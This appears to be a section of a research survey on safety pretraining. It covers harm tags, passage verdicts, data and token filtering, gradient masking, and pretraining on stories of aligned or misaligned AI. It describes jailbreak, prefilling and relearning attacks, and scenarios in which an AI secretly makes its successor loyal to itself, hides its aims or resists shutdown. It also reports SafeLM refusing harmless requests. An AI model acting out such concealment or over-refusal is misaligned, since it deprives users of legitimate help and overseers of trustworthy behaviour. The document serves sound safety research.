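
### Attack success after benign fine-tuning

After instruction tuning that included safety examples, all of Maini and colleagues' models had an attack success rate close to zero, including the one pretrained on raw web text. The differences appeared only after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

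| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these and the harm tag | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. This fits the earlier finding that a model pretrained with some toxic posts was easier to detoxify. A general loss of ability is unlikely to be the reason, because the safest-text model did about as well as the others on standard benchmarks (42.7% on average, against 42.8% for raw text).

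Adding rewritten text to the safest text lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points. The drop was 5.2 points compared with raw web text, but those two corpora also differ in whether they contain the original harmful passages. Some of the gain could come from the style or quality of the new text, because no control model was trained on safe documents rewritten in the same classroom style. The refusals and moral education articles have a more obvious effect, since they show the model how to respond to a harmful request.

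The tag worked much better in pretraining than in fine-tuning. A model first trained on it during instruction tuning had an attack success rate of about 30% after benign fine-tuning, nearly four times that of the model pretrained with it. Pretraining also exposes a model to far more tagged text, so this comparison has the same ambiguity as Korbak and colleagues'. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) later tested the released models and found that rewriting combined with tags also held up better than rewriting alone against a direct edit of the activations.

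SafeLM may refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Safe Data* that SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies, and declined to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was not "culturally appropriate". It scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 27% for their baseline, although SafeLM had trained on about six times as many tokens.

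Maini and colleagues say the tag's primary goal is to separate the representations of safe and unsafe content. Their experiments measure behaviour, which cannot show whether the tag separated them.

### Probes at three depths

Sam and colleagues tested this with probes and also varied when the interventions began. One model trained with them from the start of its 600 billion tokens. Two others trained on only safe text for the first 120 billion (20%) or 360 billion (60%) tokens before the interventions began, and a fourth trained on only safe text throughout. The researchers ran these schedules both with the full recipe and with the tag left out.

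They then trained linear probes to separate web documents that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it rated unsafe. The probes used activations from the first, 13th and last of the models' 24 layers.

With the tag, starting the interventions earlier clearly improved how well the probes separated the two kinds of document, and starting at 0% worked best. Without the tag, earlier starts helped only slightly. The trends were similar at all three depths, although the final layer gave the cleanest separation. They also held after instruction tuning, so the difference made in pretraining survived at least one later stage of training. Sam and colleagues found the clearest differences in behaviour after benign fine-tuning, but they report no probes from that stage, so their results do not show whether the separation lasts as long as the safer behaviour.

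A model whose interventions start earlier also sees more tagged, rewritten and refusal text. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more such text did not consistently make the models safer. That is a fair answer for behaviour but not for the probe results, because separation improved steadily the earlier the interventions began. The amount of intervention text could explain that whole trend. A better test would give every model the same number of tagged and rewritten documents, placed early for some models and late for others.

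### Cleaner separation, but not safer text

If a better representation of harm made models safer by itself, the 0% start should win on behaviour too. It often did not:

| Measurement | Best start |
|---|---|
| Linear probes, with the tag | 0% |
| Linear probes, without the tag | 0%, by a small margin |
| Base model, ordinary decoding | 20% or 60% |
| Instruction-tuned model, ordinary decoding | 20% or 60% |
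| After benign fine-tuning, ordinary decoding | About 20% |
| All three stages, SafeBeam | 0% |
| GCG attack, ordinary decoding | Little difference |
| GCG attack, SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

Decoding explains most of the mismatch. Ordinary decoding picks tokens by likelihood and does not penalise a continuation that the model represents as harmful. Recognising harmful text can even help a model continue it convincingly, since harmful text is usually followed by more of the same. SafeBeam uses this recognition to discard candidates, so it gets a clearer signal from a model that separates harmful from harmless text more cleanly.

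This explains why the 0% start does well with SafeBeam, but not why it does worse than a later start under ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues suggest that early interventions may interfere with learning basic representations, while later ones build on representations that are already stable. Their benchmark results give this explanation little support. The model with the 0% start had the highest average score (37.2%, compared with 36.7% for the 20% start and 35.6% for the 60% start), and one would expect a lower score if it had learned basic representations badly.

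Another possibility is that the tagged corpus contains the original harmful passages as well as the rewritten ones. A model that starts at 0% gets more training in predicting the harmful passages, which may also make it better at writing them. One test would be to tag harmful text as before but exclude the passages themselves from the training loss, so that the model learns to predict the tag but not the harmful text. A later section compares these timing results with those for a different intervention.

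The GCG result also does not fit the simple account, because the model with the cleanest separation was not the hardest to attack with SafeBeam on, even though SafeBeam relies on the tag's probability. A probe's score on ordinary web documents may be a poor predictor of how the model handles prompts that an attacker has optimised against it. A string that makes a harmful request look harmless to the model would also lower the tag's probability.

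### What does the tag teach?

The tag gives the model one more token to predict, and a short calculation shows what that requires. In harmful documents, the tag fills about one position in 20, and in safe documents it never appears. If q is the probability, given the text so far, that the document is one of the tagged ones, the best prediction for the tag at the next position is

P(tag) = 0.05 × q

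If a model estimates an 80% chance that a document is labeled harmful, it should give the tag a probability of 4%. Predicting the tag well therefore requires estimating how likely the document is to have that label.

That estimate has to be available in the final layer, where the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the activation with the token's unembedding vector. Training on the tag pushes the final activations of harmful documents towards the tag's vector and those of safe documents away from it, which is almost exactly the separation a linear probe measures. Better separation in the final layer is therefore close to a direct consequence of the training objective, and would probably appear for any label a model can predict from the text. The improvement in the first and 13th layers is more interesting because it suggests that the tag also affects earlier computation.

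The random placement limits how much the model has to learn about content. The first tag appears after about 20 tokens on average, and about 5% of harmful documents (0.95⁶⁰) have no tag in their first 60 positions. Once a tag has appeared, the model can predict further tags by attending to the first one, without detecting whether the passage is harmful. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to recognise harm from the words themselves near the start of a document, where the subject or the type of website may be enough to predict a tag.

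Sam and colleagues' probe results are also hard to interpret because the labels in their test data come from the same safety rubric that Maini and colleagues used to decide which text was harmful. If the scorers rate every mention of weapons as unsafe, a model trained with the tags learns to do the same and then scores higher on the probe for agreeing with them. A higher AUC therefore shows that the model has learned the rubric's category better, but not that it has a richer concept of harm, such as one that distinguishes a threat from a news report about a threat.

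Some evidence suggests that labelling documents for one property can also change how a model represents others. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) placed labels before documents and excluded the labels from the loss, so their models could use the labels but were not trained to predict them. Small nonlinear probes identified a document's topic better in these models than in a model trained without labels, even when the labels graded educational quality rather than topic. Harm labels could have a similar effect, but labels that a model only receives as input may affect it differently from labels it is trained to predict.

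The small gain without tags is less circular, because those models had no special token to predict. But the rewritten passages often say explicitly that something is dangerous or wrong, so they are still a kind of label in ordinary language.

Three further tests would help show what the models learned. Researchers could test probes on requests, languages and kinds of harm that the original scorers never labelled. They could steer a model along the harm direction to see whether that direction affects refusals or only the tag. They could also train a control model with tags on a neutral subject, such as cookery. If tags improved the model's separation of cookery from other text as much as they did for harm, the gain would mostly reflect labelling in general.

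### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues object that SafeLM's tags can come before the harmful words they are supposed to mark. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words and adds a verdict after each one. A small classifier labels each passage either "Safe" or "Unsafe", and gives unsafe passages a category such as violence. An end-of-document token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model also learns to stop there. The post-training data has verdicts in the same format.

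The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without verdicts at each stage. They tested them with GCG and with *prefilling*, an attack that writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The share of responses that complied with a harmful request was:

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Prefilling | GCG |
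|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training, and pretraining added to it. Verdicts in pretraining alone did not help against prefilling and seem to have made GCG more effective. Before post-training, however, they lowered the base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. Ordinary post-training apparently removed this advantage, either by erasing what the model had learned or by leaving it with no occasion to write a verdict.

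More frequent verdicts also lowered the success rate of prefilling in smaller models, from 33% with passages of up to 1,000 words to 21% with passages of up to 100 words.

The models trained with verdicts at both stages also judged responses more accurately. They flagged 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for models trained with verdicts only in post-training, though slightly more of their warnings were false. The gap narrowed as model size increased to 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested, so pretraining on verdicts may add less at the scale of current systems.

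These results all measure behaviour, since the paper reports no analysis of activations. The verdicts suggest that the model recognises harm better, but it might have a similar representation either way and just have had more practice at reporting it. The four models in the table would suit a probing study. If probes showed that the model with verdicts only in pretraining still separated safe from harmful text after post-training, the representation would have survived without affecting behaviour.

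The protection survives fine-tuning only with two added measures. In the main tests, the researchers mixed about 30 examples from the original post-training into the new data and made each response begin with a verdict. Attack success was then 0% after benign fine-tuning and 7% after training on harmful answers. Without these measures, the rates rose to 20.8% and 79.5%. Nobody can enforce the measures once a model's weights are public.

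Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects to test the limits of filtering and rewriting. Their models were allowed to learn that a particular drug causes heart failure, but had to refuse to name a drug that would cause it. Models trained without any statements that went from a dangerous effect to a drug still answered 43.2% of the forbidden questions correctly after benign fine-tuning. When those statements were rewritten as warnings, the rate was 62.0%, presumably because a warning still names the drug. Verdicts reduced the rate to 2.2%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought it close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%.

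## Removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus

In the invented world of drugs, the model could not name a dangerous drug once every mention of the drug's effect had been removed from the corpus. Real corpora are harder to clean because hazardous knowledge is scattered across hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a corpus of that size and pretrained models on the rest. The models remained largely ignorant of the subject even after far more retraining than earlier safeguards had withstood. The study measured which questions the models could answer, and only a few other experiments bear on how a filtered model represents the missing subject.

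### A two-stage filter

The corpus had about 410 million web documents (500 billion tokens), followed by a midtraining mixture of 50 billion tokens with more scientific text. The filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers that experts had selected. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, pass without further checks. On a labelled test set, this search caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

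O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document the term list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little text to reach that total, so the results do not reflect a shorter training run.

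### Scores on hazardous and general knowledge

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Models can guess many of the answers, since always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for chance. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a *cloze* version, which compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, without showing the options together.

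| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze version but 9 to 10 points above chance on multiple choice. They may have learned some of the subject from general biology, or the answer options may still contain clues. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain why they scored lower than the unfiltered models, since extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised both groups' scores by about 2 points. The weakly filtered model's higher average on general tests comes almost entirely from one reading-comprehension test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

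O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology text during midtraining, expecting it to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the text, though false, made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the tests.

### Resistance to later training

The comparison safeguard was *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that trains a model to scramble the activations that hazardous text produces. Before tampering, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the cloze version.

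Filtering withstood further training better than circuit breaking did. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on text about the filtered subject itself, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times as much training as post-training safeguards withstood.

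They concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run more. They expect a shortage of suitable text to be the greater obstacle. Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped in that case, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack.

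### Ignorance and the speed of relearning

A natural explanation for this resistance is that the filtered models have nothing left to recover. An October 2026 proof shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) treat the harmful documents as a random sample D, drawn independently of the safe ones. If a filter removes all of D, training never uses it, and the finished parameters Θ are statistically independent of it:

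I(D; Θ) = 0

Here I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means nobody could work out from the parameters which documents the sample contained. But it does not constrain how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters, and that response affects how much each step of later training achieves.

Safe text can teach a model features that make a harmful task easy to learn. Similarly, a Spanish speaker and a Finnish speaker who know no Portuguese would both score zero on a Portuguese test, but the Spanish speaker would learn the language faster. Even models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues construct a tiny model that has no information about a task but masters it in one training step, so a lack of information does not guarantee slow relearning.

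They also re-tested O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, even when neither model's outputs had changed before retraining began. Their claim in the introduction that the original resistance was an artifact is too strong. In the comparison where the filtered model caught up on the questions used for retraining, it still scored 54% on held-out questions, against 60% for the unfiltered model, though that gap is uncertain with three runs each. The runs lasted only 293 steps, and the researchers accept in their discussion that filtering can slow an attack. The 10,000-step result is therefore specific to the tests used, and a developer could not treat it as a guarantee.

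The order of training matters too. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments with a small model and harmless stand-in tasks, relearning a task tended to take longer when the task first appeared early in training and more unrelated text followed it.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole newspaper report about a new hospital wing, even if only one sentence covers treating sepsis. Rathi and Radford's method can exclude just the medical words. Neither of its two variants trains the model to predict the excluded tokens. *Loss masking* leaves them in the input as context, while *removal* replaces them with a placeholder.

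Filtering individual tokens requires a label for each one. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample using medical features from a sparse autoencoder, then trained a small classifier to label the rest of the corpus. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

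Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's representations of the target subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

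The last figure is far below the tenfold margin in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and post-training safeguards, and one measured recovery by prediction loss while the other used test scores. How much more durable filtering is than a later safeguard depends on the comparison.

When the researchers flipped a small share of the labels at random, the filter lost much of its effect. Setting the classifier to remove more text can compensate for label errors in larger models, but it somewhat reduces the models' general ability.

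### Choosing where knowledge is stored

*Gradient masking* also depends on labels but keeps the labelled text in the corpus. The labels determine which parameters the text can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the target subject and delete that part after training. For a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Training treats three groups of text differently:

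| Text | Parts active while reading | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so deleting it does little damage.

The method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter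 that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and biology was the knowledge to be removed. At any given level of general ability, it predicted biology text less well than models trained with either a weak filter, which removed articles classified as biology, or a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient masking needed roughly 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. Relearning biology took 350 steps with gradient masking or the strict filter, 325 with the weak filter and 50 with RMU.

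In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate module for each restricted subject, so a developer can switch any of them off. When the labels were complete, switching off the modules closely matched filtering. When half the labels were missing, the model without its modules predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through, so the modular method removed more knowledge but still left a good deal in place. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

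### What do filtered models represent?

O'Brien and colleagues do not establish how missing knowledge shows up in a model's internal representations, and they released their models partly so that others could investigate. The most direct evidence so far comes from Rathi and Radford, whose probes could identify medical text in filtered models but struggled to distinguish two specialties.

Filtering may preserve a broad category while removing the distinctions within it. This would fit the work on co-occurrence, where broad contrasts occupy earlier dimensions than fine ones and the months still form a circle after every direct link between them is deleted. Rathi and Radford's explanation, unfamiliar vocabulary, is simpler. Probing the filtered models on medical questions phrased entirely in everyday words would help decide between the two explanations.

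Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that could test for missing knowledge more directly. They take a model's activations on a question that names a concept, such as Harry Potter, and subtract its activations on the same question with the name disguised. Across many such questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models they tested, the differences were more closely aligned for Harry Potter than for authors invented for a benchmark.

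Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal test would use a model pretrained without the concept, but they consider this too expensive. The models O'Brien and colleagues released come close to this, although their filter surely missed some documents. Researchers could compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on the removed subject without any new pretraining.

Probing a model's activations could miss the difference between filtering and unlearning. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and used their activations to identify which answer they recognised as correct. When a prompt told the models to hide what they knew, the method still found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions they could not answer. After unlearning, its accuracy fell to the level for questions they could not answer.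 But Dingeto accepts earlier findings that light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge. A probe that finds nothing is therefore evidence about what the activations contain now, but provides little evidence about how quickly the model could relearn the missing knowledge.

### Knowledge and disposition

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models trained on filtered data durably lacked knowledge of a branch of biology. But Maini and colleagues' model trained on only the safest text became less safe after benign fine-tuning than one trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters target different things. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them prevents a model from learning it. A disposition, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can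 form it from whatever text remains. For example, a model trained without insults can still learn words for people's faults and how to address someone, but it could not work out the year an obscure treaty was signed from such general knowledge.

To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better and was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained example answers. This supports the distinction, but the comparison with biology is loose because the models, filters, attacks and definitions of success all differed. The biology tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, while the compliance tests also count whether it tries to help. A model that tried to help with a hazardous request but lacked the knowledge would therefore look safer on the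 biology tests than on the compliance tests.

Knowledge is not always concentrated in a few documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short passages in otherwise English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from benign text, and cites cybersecurity as an area where attack and defence are closely intertwined. Filtering can also change a model's dispositions, at least initially. In Longpre and colleagues' study, the models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text. The difficulty is making such a change last, or getting the model to recognise what it should avoid.

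Rathi and Radford's account of where filtering works is based on distinctive vocabulary instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises breadth, and finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Biology is precise, broad and full of technical terms, so its results fit all three accounts.

The plot of a little-known novel would be a better test case, because it consists of precise facts about a narrow subject, expressed in everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues' account predicts that filtering would durably remove knowledge of the plot, and Rathi and Radford's predicts that the filtered model would then have trouble recognising questions about it and therefore learning to refuse them.

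Adding text may affect a model's dispositions more than removing text does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), covered in the next section, found that filtering out text about AI brought only marginal gains once the corpus included documents about AI behaving well.

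## Text about AI and the model's picture of itself

Pretraining corpora contain many stories, essays and research papers in which AI systems lie, seek power or turn on people. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that this text can make a model behave the same way. Misaligned behaviour here means acting against the aims of the people who build or use the system, for example by resisting shutdown. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what an AI does in such text. Post-training then teaches it to answer as an AI assistant, and what it learned about AIs may carry over to its own behaviour.

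In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on corpora that differed mainly in what they contained about AI. They call their target the *alignment prior*, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model draws on when a prompt assigns it a particular character.

### Four corpora and a two-choice test

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion. The first model used unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of midtraining documents. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", were enough on their own to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". To catch nearly every negative portrayal of AI, the researchers accepted many false positives,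 including a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at a university.

The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of tokens. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each one, an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one set of documents and the aligned option in the other, and each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

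The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each set. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

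| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned stories | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned stories | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison. The same kinds of generator wrote both sets of documents about the same scenarios, in nearly equal numbers, so style and quantity can hardly explain differences of 42 and 34 percentage points. The AI's behavior in the documents must have mattered.

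The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The unfiltered model already scored close to the 50% expected from random choices, and misaligned stories moved it only to about that level. On the textbook questions, the stories made no difference. Misaligned text had a larger effect when the researchers added it only in a final billion tokens of training, where the rate on matching questions reached 74%.

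The filtering result is also ambiguous. Such a broad filter removes ordinary writing about science, software and the military too, and the researchers did not train a comparison model with the same number of unrelated documents removed. On a personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on negative traits such as psychopathy. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

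The kind of positive text also matters. In a side experiment, the researchers added fiction during midtraining, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than the scenario documents. They suggest this may be because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because the scenario documents resemble the test. The textbook questions only partly address the second possibility, since the same model wrote them in the same two-choice format about similar risks.

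### What survives later training

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives their rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents, under three system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation):

| Pretraining data | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 41% | 34% |
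| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| With misaligned stories | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| With aligned stories | 13% | 12% | 9% |

The model given aligned stories kept most of its advantage. More surprisingly, the model given misaligned stories ended up below the unfiltered baseline under every prompt. The researchers suggest that, as Li and colleagues argued about toxic posts, bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more examples of it. But when the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining, the model ended at 45% without a system prompt, above the baseline, so familiarity with misaligned AIs is not enough to make post-training more effective.

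The system prompts offer another check on the hypothesis that expectations about AI are responsible. In the simplest version of that hypothesis, reminding a model that it is an AI should make it choose the misaligned option more often. The unfiltered model's rate rose by 6 points on these questions and by 10 on the textbook questions, but the rate did not rise for the model given misaligned stories, although that model had seen the most text about misbehaving AIs.

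Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models roughly kept the rates they had after post-training. This is encouraging for the aligned stories, but it does not show that the effects of pretraining outlast those of post-training, because the unfiltered model did not return to its earlier rate either. They also ran a harsher test for *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data such as bad medical advice (covered in a later section). All four models were susceptible, and no pretraining corpus gave consistent protection.

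Each condition had only one pretraining run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The reported errors of one or two points reflect changes in the wording and order of the options, so they don't show how much a new random seed would change the results. The 36-point drop from aligned stories is probably too large to be due to the seed. The surprising result, an 8-point gap between the unfiltered model and the one given misaligned stories, is less certain. That model's rate also fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed, and the researchers can't explain why.

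### Larger models and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

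On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In ordinary chat tests, both kinds of document left the model at least as well aligned as the third copy, and on most tests the kind made little difference. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the misaligned documents helped more. On tests of the models as agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

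OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaved. This could also explain the surprising result in the smaller models. Both sets describe aligned and misaligned conduct and the reasons for each, so either could teach a model to tell the two apart. The distinction would then be easier to decode from the model's internal representations, and post-training could determine which conduct the model chooses.

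In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their developers' specification of how they should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents were about.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of effect can be fragile. Their models, with up to 110 billion parameters, assigned ships to trade routes. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with decisions that put profit above the charter cut this to 13%.

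Both versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often used the charter's ideas, and sometimes its exact words, in its written reasoning before choosing profit anyway. A few conflicting examples can therefore change a model's behavior without changing how it describes its principles, so asking a model about itself is a poor way to measure what midtraining has changed.

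### A sincere AI or a patient one?

A different objection concerns what the aligned stories teach. A story in which an AI behaves well fits a sincere AI, but it also fits one that hides its aims until it can safely act on them. Suppose that training works roughly like Bayesian updating, so that a base model weighs the two characters by how well each predicts the text:

new odds = old odds × P(text | sincere) / P(text | concealing)

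If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of the sincere AI and both characters would behave identically in every story, the fraction is 1, and the odds would still be 3 to 1 after a million stories.

One reply is that text about the two characters would differ. Writers who plant a hidden threat usually reveal it later, and a factual report would mention a betrayal that someone had discovered. Suppose a concealing AI would give itself away in 1% of stories. A hundred independent stories without a betrayal would multiply the odds against concealment by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, raising them to about 8 to 1. Stories set long after an AI's release, in which it passes up many good opportunities to betray people, would be stronger evidence. Tice and colleagues' documents also explain why the AI rejected the misaligned option, which helps if the narrator is reliable.

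This reply works best if the deceptive AI is impatient. A more careful one might act only in circumstances that writers don't describe and testers can't stage, and the fraction would again be close to 1. Thousands of documents from a few generators are also far from independent evidence. The two-choice test can't distinguish a concealing AI from an aligned one, because both would choose the aligned option, but evidence from inside the model might help.

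### Three senses of self-representation

Tice and colleagues measured their models' choices but did not examine activations. They released the models partly so that others could, but no published study appears to have used them for this yet. *Synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero*, which presents a related method covered in the next section, also lists measuring that method's effect on model internals as a priority for future work.

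A search for the model's "picture of itself" could be looking for any of three things:

| Sense | What the model represents | Where it would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| A concept of AI | What AI systems are like | Predicting what the ship's computer does next in a science-fiction film |
| A concept of the assistant role | How a helpful adviser talks and acts | Continuing an interview with a careers counsellor |
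| Self-reference | What "I" refers to when the model speaks, and which text is its own | Telling its own summary from someone else's |

A model could have the first two without the third. For example, a base model can write lines for both a murderous computer and a patient counsellor without treating either as itself.

Self-fulfilling misalignment requires three steps. The corpus has to change the model's concept of AI, the assistant role has to draw on that concept, and the model has to speak in that role. The base-model tests mostly examine the first step, because their prompts begin with "You are an artificial intelligence" and so supply the other two. The tests after post-training come closer to covering all three, although many of their scenarios still make clear that an AI is making the choice.

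When a language model says "I", the word could refer to several things. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) defines a self-conception as a model's representation of what "I" refers to and its judgements about whether that thing would survive various changes. The study trained models on five candidates for what "I" refers to: the weights, a single running instance, the whole model family, a goal and a set of preferences. A model that identifies with its weights should judge that deleting them would end its existence, while one that identifies with its model family might not.

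### The Assistant Axis

The assistant role is the best studied of the three. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters and answer the same 240 questions as each. They averaged the activations over each character's responses to get one or two vectors per character, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the evaluator end.

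They defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as a difference of means:

axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the character vectors

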